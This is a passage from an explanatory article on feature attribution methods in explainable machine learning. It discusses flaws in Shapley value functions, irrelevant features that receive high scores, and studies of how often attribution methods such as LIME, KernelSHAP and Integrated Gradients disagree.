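| $x_1$ | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| $11x_1-10x_2$ | 5.5 and −5 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

All three models give the same output for every input that can occur. Their interventional values differ because the calculation also uses the models' outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are different. A developer could therefore change the scores without changing any real prediction, for example to move credit away from a feature that a regulator dislikes. Conditional values resist this manipulation, but they are the same whether the model uses $x_1$ or $x_2$.

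A value function can separate the three models only by using their outputs for impossible inputs. Defenders of interventional values can reply that the formulas differ and that an explanation of a formula should show this. That reply is sound for someone debugging the model, but it gives an applicant little reason to care about a score of 5.5 that depends on the model's outputs for people who cannot exist.

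### Irrelevant features with high scores

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise an objection to Shapley values that applies even when all features are independent and every input is possible. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were dropped, and irrelevant otherwise. They prove that, for any number of features above two or three, irrelevant features have misleading Shapley values in some yes-or-no classifiers.

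A small example comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. Two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it returns 3/2 if $x_2=1$ and −1/2 if $x_2=0$. At the input (1, 1), fixing $x_1$ guarantees the output of 1, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The second column below contains the usual value function, and the other two contain alternatives that Létoffé and colleagues propose:

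| Features fixed | Average output | Share of inputs with an output of 1 | Is an output of 1 guaranteed? (yes = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0 and 1/4 | 1/2 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

With the usual value function, the relevant feature, $x_1$, scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 1/4. Fixing $x_1$ first raises the average by 1/4, while fixing it second lowers the average by 1/4, so its two contributions cancel.

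One can defend the usual scores as correct, but they can still mislead. $x_2$ is irrelevant only to whether the output stays at 1. If $x_1$ changes to 0, $x_2$ decides whether the output rises to 3/2 or falls to −1/2. The model does use $x_2$; otherwise the dummy axiom would have given it a score of 0. But someone who sees a score of 0 for $x_1$ is unlikely to guess that $x_1$ alone guarantees the output.

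Létoffé and colleagues, two of whom wrote the original refutation, blame the value function and keep the Shapley value. Both of their alternative value functions correct this example, and the four axioms still hold. But the share of matching inputs doesn't always work. For the classifier "$x_1$ AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$)" at the input (0, 0, 1), $x_1=0$ guarantees an output of 0, so the other two features are irrelevant. The usual scores are −0.417, −0.042 and 0.083, and using the share of matching inputs only reverses their signs, so the irrelevant features still get nonzero scores.

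Scores in the guarantee column are always zero for irrelevant features and positive for relevant ones. They are harder to compute than the usual scores, even for circuits that have fast exact algorithms for the usual scores. They can also discard too much information. For $100x_1+x_2$ at (1, 1), with each feature 0 or 1, only fixing both features guarantees the exact output, so each gets 1/2 although the first matters a hundred times as much. Allowing the output to change by up to 1 would give the first feature all the credit. Users of this method therefore have to choose and report a tolerance.

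Proving that bad cases exist for any number of features doesn't show how often they occur in practice. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) examined two published decision trees and called the frequency of misleading rankings "non-negligible". Létoffé and colleagues ran the SHAP software on six small trees with 16 or 24 possible inputs each. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one on 4 to 15 inputs per tree. When they used the share of matching inputs instead, this didn't happen on any input. The trees came from an earlier paper that collected counterexamples, so these figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary models.

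### How often do attribution methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted different top features, different feature rankings and opposite signs as disagreement. All but one thought the sizes of the scores could not be compared directly between methods.

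Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. On COMPAS, a seven-feature data set about criminal defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several of a neural network's predictions. For a network that classified news texts, most pairs put fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 words in the same positions. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP when they scored the same image regions, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

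Some of their measures need a comparison with chance. For COMPAS, they report the share of top-five features that two methods have in common. With only seven features, two random rankings share 71 per cent of their top five on average, so even a fairly high figure can mean little agreement beyond chance.

In a second study, 25 participants saw pairs of explanations that the researchers had selected for strong disagreement. When participants noticed a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7 per cent. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about whether the explanation matched their intuition, which favours explanations that seem plausible. Of the 14 people who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules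 of thumb and about a third had no clear way to resolve them.

Later work found disagreement even within a single method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, notes that attributions depend on how the method covers parts of the image. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models with the same predictions on 24 data sets. Attributions agreed well between models of the same type, but much less between models of different types, such as a tree model and a linear one. This can happen without any error because identical predictions can come from different formulas, as the three models in the table above show.

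*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree. This makes the explanations more consistent, but it changes the model.

### Different questions or wrong answers?

Sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues found, because they ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended. The pattern of agreement also suggests the methods measure different things. On COMPAS, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs agreed only weakly with each other.

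Attribution methods can rank inputs differently even when their values are exact. For the linear model $2x_1+x_2$ at the input (1, 5) with a baseline of zero, the gradients are 2 and 1, so $x_1$ ranks first. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give 2 and 5, so $x_2$ ranks first. The rankings differ because the gradient measures the effect of a small increase in each input, while the other three methods divide up the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline.

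*GRANITE* (2026) applies this idea by defining disagreement as only the differences that come from how methods mask features or treat interactions. It then looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. Sarpong and Commey go further and call the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed". That is fair for the linear example, but two methods that estimate the same quantity can't both be right if their results differ.

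| What differs | Example | Does more sampling help? |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Gradient and Shapley value, or two baselines | No |
| The model | Two random seeds, or a tree and a linear model | No |
| The random sample | Two short runs of KernelSHAP | Yes |
| A systematic error | An uncorrected tree surrogate, or a software fault | No |

To separate these causes, an analyst can first check that both methods explain the same output of the same model with the same baseline. The analyst can then run them on a linear model, where Integrated Gradients and Shapley values must be equal, so any difference is an error. If the methods agree there but still differ on the real network after more samples and integration steps, the difference probably comes from how they treat interactions between inputs.
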